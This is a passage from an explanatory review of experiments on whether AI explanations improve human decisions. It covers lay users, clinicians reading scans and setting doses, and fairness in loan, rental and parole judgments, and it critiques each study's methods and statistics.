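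The visual puzzles fit the effort theory better. Explanations did not help with them, even though the rule behind a puzzle, like the path through a maze, is hard to find but should be easy to test once someone states it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had trouble translating words into shapes and positions. Written directions through a maze require the same kind of translation, and they did not help either. This is still a guess, because nobody measured how much effort the students needed to check the explanations.

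The effort theory can also explain Bansal's results on reviews. To check whether the highlighted words represent a review fairly, people have to read the review, and once they have read it they already know whether it is positive or negative.

### Does feedback make explanations more useful?

People might also learn from experience which answers and explanations to distrust, but only if they find out whether their decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues recorded which of the 74 studies in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis gave participants this feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When participants had both, the pair did somewhat better than either alone (g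 = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48), but the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

This is a correlation across studies. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them randomized which participants received it, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. For example, Bansal's experiment, one of the ten, used an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes it easier for a person and the AI together to outperform either alone.

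The two figures also don't measure what the explanations contributed, because the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI, not with people who saw only the AI's predictions. Participants in both Bansal's and Alufaisan's experiments received feedback, and in neither did they decide significantly better with explanations than with the AI's answers alone. The re-analysis is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns feedback, as Berger and colleagues recommend.

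A recent experiment shows that feedback is not always enough. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and learned after each decision whether their own answer was right. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a written explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

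Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, but people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, they followed both its correct and its wrong predictions more often, and the increase for wrong predictions was about as large or larger. People were better at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones when they saw the predictions alone. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them overdone, but they did slow people down. Each participant made only 20 decisions after six practice trials, so longer experience might have helped.

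### Higher accuracy without better error detection

More information about how an AI reached its answer can make people more accurate without making them better at catching its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave an overall verdict based on each car's photographs and technical specifications. One group saw only this verdict. The other groups also saw written explanations, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

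Accuracy rose from 61.8% in the group that saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% in the group that saw everything. The formula shows where the gain came from:

- Overall verdict only: 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8
- Everything: 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9

The higher agreement rate added 7.2 points, and the lower recovery rate subtracted 2.1. The differences in recovery among the four groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that seeing everything made people worse at catching mistakes, but it also provides no evidence that they got better. All four groups would have scored 75% if they had accepted every verdict.

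Written explanations alone produced a weaker version of the same pattern. They raised accuracy because people accepted more of the correct verdicts, but they had little effect on recovery (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without).

When the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who could see this corrected 25.0% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% of those who could not. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement made no difference. People treated agreement as evidence that the AI was right, although the researchers had selected the cars so that it was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. In a real system, agreement might well indicate a more reliable answer, and the participants got no feedback that could have shown them that it did not in this study.

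The value of this result depends on the person's role. A company that wants as many correct decisions as possible might welcome the extra five points. But if the person's job is to catch the AI's errors, the added information didn't help them do it.

### Alternatives to explanations

A simple alternative is to show the probability the model gives each answer. This works only if the model gives lower probabilities when it is wrong. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, and the students who saw them had the highest accuracy, though not by a significant margin. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and showing the probabilities did not help.

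The AI's probabilities can also be used to choose whether the AI or the person makes a decision. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI had decided whenever the probabilities of its top two options differed by more than ten percentage points, and the student had decided otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same students made every decision. The researchers present this only as a benchmark, since they applied the rule to existing answers and did not test it on new people.

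Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept the AI's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which this reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

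In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, then tested whether changing the advice would help further. Participants answered two law-school questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. Some saw ordinary advice, while others saw advice with a warning to check it, advice with the uncertain words highlighted, or guidance that did not state the answer directly. The changes reduced overreliance but usually made people reject more good advice too. Only the warning, which was the simplest change, improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, and it did so only on the law-school questions.

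The same trade-off appeared in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), where an AI that played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject correct advice more often. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed an AI when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. Explanations and other interventions made people better at this in seven studies, made them worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices.

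People with experience in a task may be able to use explanations differently, to decide which cases to leave to an AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, in which 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants chose whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, whose answers they did not see until the end. Some participants, selected at random, first saw charts of how the AI generally used each factor. They then judged their own abilities more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's approach differed from their own and made them less overconfident. Because participants chose before seeing the AI's answers, the charts could not help them spot a mistake in a particular answer.

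## Do explanations help doctors and other clinicians?

Clinicians can check an AI's reasons against their expert knowledge, and some, especially those with less experience, make better decisions when they see explanations. But the improvement over seeing only the AI's answer is usually small, and explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, despite their expertise.

### A biased model and its heatmaps

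*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would alert clinicians to a faulty model. The researchers showed nine short case descriptions to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each description covered a patient with acute respiratory failure and included the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

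This comparison uses eight of the nine vignettes. Two came without AI, and clinicians' accuracy on those, 73.0%, is the baseline. Three came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

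| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, the heatmaps added 1.5 points, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better (calculated before rounding) than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Clinicians who realised that the biased predictions were worthless could have ignored them and stayed near 73%. Even a 7.2-point gain from the heatmaps would leave clinicians who saw them about four points below that.

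In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps did contain a clue to this bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia.

Jabbour suggested that clinicians did not act on this because they would have had to understand both the explanation and what it meant. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model but not what the model detected there. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that it treats density as a sign of age, and that it gives age too much weight. Pneumonia is more common in old age, so a high estimate for an 85-year-old would not look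 absurd. Even a clinician who recognised the model's error would have had to make the diagnosis unaided, which is the limitation that Fok and Weld describe. Heatmaps can also misrepresent the model, so a sceptical clinician might dismiss a strange one as faulty. The experiment cannot show which of these reasons applied.

### Doses of fluid and insulin

Many treatment decisions have no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure only how much advice changes a doctor's decision. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor handled 16 cases. Some came with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen,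 some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's suggested doses and feature scores explaining them.

The AI's suggestion shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from the doses they chose without advice. With an explanation added, the average shift was 85 millilitres an hour, and the shift in vasopressor doses was the same with or without an explanation. Explanations therefore did not make doctors follow the AI more closely, but they may still have been useful. If an explanation led doctors to follow good suggestions more and bad ones less, the average shift might not change.

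The doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness, 1.97 out of 5 from senior doctors and 2.22 from less senior ones. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained suggestions. Some doctors commented that the factors listed were not physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in that AI is attractive partly because it can find patterns doctors do not notice, but an explanation that cites such a pattern is unlikely to persuade a doctor.

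In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first unaided, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and a list of reasons. Their average error, measured against a dose that three specialists had agreed on for each case, fell from 1.14 units unaided to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the reasons added. The improvement from adding the reasons was not statistically significant. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly over the course of the study, while more experienced ones barely changed. Everyone saw the same cases under all three conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

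The researchers then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. For ten cases, they shuffled the scores among the patient's features and had experts confirm that the results made no medical sense. They showed clinicians these false explanations alongside the AI's usual dose recommendation, without warning them. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it does not show how much the doses themselves got worse, and only eight clinicians took part. Still, the result suggests that clinicians do take in the explanations they see, and that those who gain most from good explanations are also the most vulnerable to false ones.

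The researchers had adjusted the genuine explanations in this study to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin had been cut the day before and his blood sugar had then risen. The original explanation showed this combination pushing the model's recommended dose down. Experts judged that to be wrong, so the researchers added a constraint that made the explanation show a push upwards. Changes like this raised the explanations' agreement with experts on the most influential factors from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the combination really had lowered the model's recommended dose, the corrected explanation would hide that error from the doctor.

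### Scans, X-rays and photographs

Some of the best results for explanations come from marking images to show clinicians where to look. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 readers from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three sessions: without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. The annotated verdicts made readers less likely to reject the AI when it was right and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

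The final version of the study, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*), reports that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who gets 80% of scans right unaided would get about 88% right with such advice. The figure includes the benefit of the AI's verdict as well as any benefit from the annotations. It also leaves out the 20% of cases in which the AI was wrong.

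The study's other main finding was that readers lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. This is partly because the AI was usually right, so a hospital with a less accurate AI might see the opposite.

Unlike the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment, annotations of this kind make the AI's answer easy to check, because a trained reader can look at the marked spot and see whether there is blood. Annotations also seem to help non-specialists most. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, correct annotated advice helped doctors from internal and emergency medicine, but radiologists were already so accurate on most of the cases that they had little room to improve.

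Easy-to-follow explanations can still make physicians more likely to accept a wrong answer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a chest X-ray experiment that compared local explanations of each image with global explanations of the AI. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones, so they failed to correct about three-quarters of its errors with either kind. By these figures, local explanations give higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time.

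Other image studies found little or no gain in accuracy. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. An AI model's explanations compared parts of each image with typical examples the model had learned. According to the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), the model's predictions cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and the explanations did not reduce it significantly further. The explanations made the sonographers more confident, but some did worse with them than without them.

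Studies of melanoma diagnosis have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations modelled on dermatologists' own criteria raised clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system but did not change their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found an improvement in accuracy.

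*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment with 153 primary care physicians. The physicians diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The answer and confidence alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and adding the written explanation raised it by 17.7, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

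Wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whereas lay people in a companion experiment often followed it, especially when it came with a written explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute the physicians' resilience to expertise, and found that medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the result is weaker evidence of resilience than it appears.

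Written explanations did clearly help in one way, by making the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. When physicians saw the AI's advice and its written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only on cases the AI got right was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first.

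### Trust is a poor guide to accuracy

Explanations seem to affect how clinicians feel about an AI more than how well they decide. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in 16 imagined uses of clinical AI, which varied in eight ways, including the AI's stated accuracy and whether it gave explanations. Explainability had a large effect on trust (coefficient 0.63), while stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). A familiar interface and agreement among colleagues also affected trust far more than accuracy did.

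The exact ratio is only a rough guide, because the effect of accuracy depends partly on how widely the stated figures varied. But if trust works similarly in hospitals, a poor system with explanations could be trusted more than a better one without them.

In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals, who wanted explanations but ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as reasons to trust an AI. People may not know what sways them, since the intensive-care doctors' opinions of explanations did not predict their prescriptions.

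Clinicians may also want explanations but trust a model no more after seeing them. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 23 health professionals decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital, using a model that predicted how severe the infection would become. Beforehand, 20 of them said they wanted to know which factors had contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. Seeing the factors did not significantly change their trust in the model, satisfaction with it or understanding of it. With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

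### Does medicine need explanations or validation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make the best-known case against relying on explanations in patient care. They argue that a heatmap leaves clinicians to guess why an area was highlighted. It may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a sign of disease or to something irrelevant in the same place. Clinicians tend to assume that the model responded to what they would have looked for, so they may credit it with sound reasoning it never used.

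The second part of their argument is that an explanation only approximates the model. It can be wrong about a particular patient, and usually nobody knows how often that happens. A doctor who relies on it adds a second possible source of error to the model's own. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather hospitals relied on thorough testing of the AI in varied groups of patients, and left explanations to developers and auditors who look for patterns across many cases. They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors prescribe with confidence because trials have shown that it works, although its mechanism is only partly understood.

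Later evidence supports much of this. In Jabbour's study, clinicians saw heatmaps that exposed a model's bias, but they mostly did not benefit. Written explanations can also mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on clinical questions and found that only 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited had driven their answers.

The best reply is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. If a model is right 90% of the time, the doctor still needs to know whether this patient is among the other 10%. Wysocki and colleagues included such a case in their experiment. A man had developed kidney problems after chemotherapy and needed to be in hospital, but the model advised discharge because its advice was based only on the severity of COVID-19. The doctor could not have detected this error from an overall accuracy figure, but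 a list of the factors behind the advice could show that chemotherapy was not among them. The comparison with paracetamol is also imperfect, because doctors have to decide case by case whether to override an AI, and they need grounds for doing so.

Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations made some clinicians less inclined to accept the model's advice automatically, but made others rely on it too much by confirming what they already believed. The evidence for both effects is weak, because every participant saw cases without explanations first, then different cases with explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which discusses the critique by Ghassemi and colleagues, concludes from other clinical studies that how much people defer to AI depends on the user and the task.

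The reply shows that doctors need information about the case in front of them, but this need not be an account of the model's reasoning. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants received one of five kinds of information about an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants did not feel that they understood the system any better. Such a record is a local form of validation, and it may give doctors much of what they want from an explanation. It has not yet been shown to work as well on a hospital ward.

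Testing the model alone is not enough either. The Copenhagen system for recognising cardiac arrest did well on past calls, but its alerts did not help dispatchers. A hospital therefore needs to know how well clinicians decide when they use the whole tool, and an explanation is worth including if it improves their decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration has gone further and called for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour's experiment gives little reason to expect such reviews to catch a biased model that testing had missed.

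### How far vignettes stand in for practice

Almost all of this evidence comes from vignettes or stored images. With these, researchers can make the explanation the only difference between two groups. They can also give clinicians wrong advice, for example from a deliberately biased model, to see how they respond, and no ethics committee would allow that with real patients.

The disadvantage is that these studies leave out much of a clinician's work. The intensive-care doctors could not watch how a patient responded to a dose before choosing the next one. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, with no medical history or examination, which may be one reason their unaided accuracy was so low. Participants also know that their answers will not affect a real patient, and they don't face the interruptions, fatigue and legal liability of a hospital shift. Even *Indirect Influences of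 Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised study, measured only simulated health outcomes.

The frequency of errors is unrealistic too. In Jabbour's experiment, half of the vignettes with AI predictions used the biased model. Clinicians who rarely see an AI fail may become less watchful than the participants were, but they would have months to learn its weaknesses, while the participants had six cases.

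For these reasons, the accuracy figures probably transfer poorly to hospitals. The difference between seeing and not seeing an explanation should transfer better, because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions. But that difference applies only to clinicians who look at the explanation. Since December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used the insulin system that He and colleagues studied. Clinicians there see the system's reasons only if they click a button.

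## Do explanations make decisions fairer?

Explanations can show people that a model is biased when it directly uses a trait such as sex or race, but there is little evidence that they make people's decisions fairer. In two experiments with biased models, people who saw explanations treated groups less equally than people who saw only the AI's answers.

### What counts as fairer

The claim that explanations improve fairness could mean that people think the system is fair, that they notice when it is biased, or that their final decisions treat groups more equally. An explanation can reassure a loan officer about a biased model, and an officer who notices the bias may still follow the model's advice. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) points out that earlier research mostly measured people's opinions of a system's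 fairness and rarely examined their decisions.

Equal treatment also needs a definition. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay:

- Demographic parity: P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)
- Equal opportunity: P(approved | woman who would repay) = P(approved | man who would repay)

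Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. The lender approves 45 men and 30 women, all of whom would repay. This satisfies equal opportunity, because the lender approves 75% of the applicants in each group who would repay. It fails demographic parity, because the lender approves 30% of women and 45% of men, a ratio of 0.67. US guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

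To equalise the approval rates, the lender could approve 15 more women, but only ten of them would repay. It could instead refuse 15 of the men, but that wouldn't help any women. The choice between equal approval rates and equal opportunity depends partly on why fewer women would repay. If past discrimination has left women with less money, equal opportunity would carry that disadvantage forward.

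Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that several standard measures of fairness cannot all hold at once when groups differ in how often their members qualify. A lender therefore has to choose among them, and an explanation could improve fairness by one measure and worsen it by another.

### Loan decisions with a biased model

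A model can discriminate through a protected feature, such as sex or race, or through a proxy feature, which reveals the trait indirectly. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people deal with both kinds of bias. They assigned a gender and a university to each borrower in about 14,000 real loan records. They set the genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, and assigned some of the women to women's colleges. They trained one model on data that included gender and another on data that included the university but not gender, so the second model could penalise women only through their colleges.

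The researchers analysed the decisions of 350 online participants, 206 of whom saw explanations. Each participant judged ten applicants with the AI's predictions, which favoured three of the five men and two of the five women. The approval ratio (women's approval rate divided by men's) was therefore 0.67 for the AI alone. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each feature had pushed the prediction towards repayment or lateness. They were faithful because both models were simple weighted sums and the charts came directly from their weights.

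The table gives the effect of adding explanations, before the researchers told anyone that the model was biased. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Approval ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Women approved (percentage points) | −13* | −7* |
| Men approved (percentage points) | −4 | 0 |

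Participants recognised that the model was unfair when the chart showed a bar for gender, but not when it showed a bar for the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions.

Oddly, people approved fewer women after recognising a bias against them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped participants rationalise the model's predictions. Some comments support this. Participants who saw the university chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, while those without a chart relied on their own impressions of it. But the bias could have affected participants even if they did not accept it. If explanations made them follow the AI more closely, as in several of the accuracy experiments, their decisions would have moved towards its approval ratio.

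Explanations also raised participants' estimated accuracy, by four percentage points with the gender model and two with the university model. But the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment data, so a participant who copied the model's bias could score as more accurate.

### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those using the university model also saw which colleges were associated with women, while the others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

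With the university model, these disclosures made decisions more equal, but only for people who also had explanations. Their approval ratio rose by 0.10 when they learned of the bias and by 0.16 when they also learned which colleges were associated with women. After learning both, they approved ten percentage points more women and about as many men as before. For people without explanations, the same disclosures raised the ratio by 0.04 and 0.06, but neither change was significant. These participants may have known that the model was biased but not which predictions the bias had affected.

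With the gender model, the disclosure raised the approval ratio by 0.09 both with and without explanations, but neither increase was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. People who had explanations did approve significantly more women.

With the university model, people who had both explanations and the full disclosure achieved an approval ratio only 0.03 higher than people who had neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The disclosure mostly undid the harm done by the explanations. An organisation that already shows explanations therefore has a reason to add such a disclosure, but the experiment gives little reason to introduce the two together to make decisions fairer.

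Even the improvement after the disclosure is uncertain. No group judged a second set of applicants without a disclosure, so practice could account for part of the change. The scoring may also understate how often participants resisted the bias, because the researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the AI, and some participants chose "neutral" when they suspected discrimination. Others trusted the model regardless, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In every condition, though, people's decisions were more equal than the model's.

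### Bids for rented rooms

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin also found that explanations made decisions less equal. Their participants acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. Each listing showed 21 features, including the host's race, and an AI predicted the lowest price the host would accept. Some participants worked with a model trained to limit racial differences in its predictions, and others with a model that had almost no such limit. In the groups with explanations, the colour behind each feature showed whether it had raised or lowered the prediction, based on its SHAP score.

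The more biased model and the explanations each made bids for Black and White hosts less equal. The researchers had checked that the more biased model's explanation charts consistently showed a large price reduction for Black hosts, so the charts did not conceal the problem.

The payment scheme may have encouraged people to use this information. Participants earned more for lower bids as long as the host would accept them, and Black hosts in the data charged less on average ($135 a night against $162), even for similar listings. Participants who used the explanation to bid less to Black hosts could therefore have been trying to earn more. Lenders and employers may be similarly tempted to follow a biased prediction when it is profitable.

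The effect did not last. When participants later bid without the AI, their bids no longer differed significantly by the host's race, whether or not they had seen explanations.

### Highlighted words about gender

In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, explanations could make decisions more or less equal, depending on which words they highlighted. The 600 online participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI gave its answer for each biography and was right about eight. Its six errors all followed gender stereotypes: it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

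The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predicted gender, such as "she" and "husband". The researchers chose biographies on which the models gave the same answers, so only the words highlighted by the explanations differed. A comparison group saw the answers without highlights.

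Highlighting words did not improve accuracy, which was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words highlighted and 56.9% with job-related words highlighted. But participants rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 when they saw gendered words highlighted and 3.53 when they saw job-related words highlighted, although its answers and errors were identical.

People who thought the AI was unfair overrode its answers more often. Participants who gave it the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its answers, while those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words than job-related ones. But they were no better at choosing which answers to override. If the AI called a woman a teacher, they tended to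 change the answer to professor whether or not that was correct.

These indiscriminate overrides nevertheless made errors more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. If "professor" is the favourable answer, this gap violates equal opportunity. Gendered highlights cut the gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, but partly by increasing mistakes about men. Job-related highlights widened the gap, because participants accepted more of the AI's stereotyped answers.

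The gap narrowed because the AI's mistakes were all in the same direction. If a model used gendered words but made no more mistakes about women than about men, people who overrode it in the same way would create a gap. People cannot tell from a model's use of gender which of its answers are wrong, or even whether its errors disadvantage women.

### A warning about ethnic bias

An explanation could instead describe the model's bias directly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Their participants were 48 Americans with no professional experience of parole decisions, half of them Black and half White. They saw each candidate's photograph, criminal record, age, sex and ethnicity, and decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation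 and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it disadvantaged and how much each feature contributed.

The researchers chose recommendations that were right half the time for every group and generated the charts at random, without using a real model. The experiment therefore measures the effect of warning people that an AI may be biased. It cannot show whether an accurate account of a model's bias would help them correct it.

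Daish and colleagues report that, on most of their measures, ethnic and sex bias were significantly lower with the charts than in unaided decisions. The improvement over balanced advice without charts was smaller. They call it marginal in their abstract but describe the decisions as significantly fairer in their conclusion. Overall accuracy was about 60% throughout.

Even the improvement over unaided decisions may only reflect the number of decisions participants made, which was eight alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers calculated the gap between groups for each participant and ignored its direction, so random gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. One changed decision moves the gap by 25 percentage points when there are four Black and four White candidates, and by about six when there are 16 of each. The measured gap would therefore shrink as the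 number of decisions grew, even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

The table compares the reported gaps in how often participants denied parole with the average gaps that would result from tossing a coin for every candidate. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendations (16) | With recommendations and charts (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap by ethnicity | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
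| Gap by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Gap from coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The reported ethnic gaps are almost the same as coin tosses would produce. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. The gap by sex also fell, although the charts covered only ethnicity. A general warning might make people more careful about both ethnicity and sex, but the change in the number of decisions would produce the same pattern. An experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition could separate these two explanations.

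Adding the charts to the recommendations also lowered participants' average usability rating from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Even after watching an introductory video, participants correctly identified the size of the displayed bias 65% of the time and the group it disadvantaged 60% of the time.

### Why a zero score for gender proves little

A feature attribution score of zero for gender does not show that a model treats men and women alike, because gender will always score zero in a model that never receives it as an input. Goyal and colleagues' university model did not receive gender, so its charts had no bar for it, yet the model had learned to penalise women's colleges.

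The effect of a proxy is easy to calculate for a model that adds up points:

average gap between women and men = points for the proxy × (share of women who have it − share of men who have it)

Suppose a credit model deducts two points for attending a women's college, and 30% of the women and none of the men attended one. The deduction lowers women's average score by 0.6 points, although gender itself contributes nothing to anyone's score. An applicant who went to a mixed university would see no sign of this gap in their own explanation.

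Real proxies are often less obvious than a women's college. Schoeffer and colleagues found that words such as "dance" and "engineering" were strongly associated with gender in the biographies. They also cite earlier work in which researchers removed explicit signs of gender, such as pronouns, but models that guessed people's occupations still made unequal errors. Even when a model receives gender as an input, an attribution method may assign gender's influence to a correlated feature.

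Conversely, a non-zero score does not prove that a model is unfair. Suppose women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record. A parole model that ignores sex will then overestimate women's risk, and one that uses sex could correct the error. Schoeffer and colleagues note that using a protected feature has left women or Black people better off in real cases.

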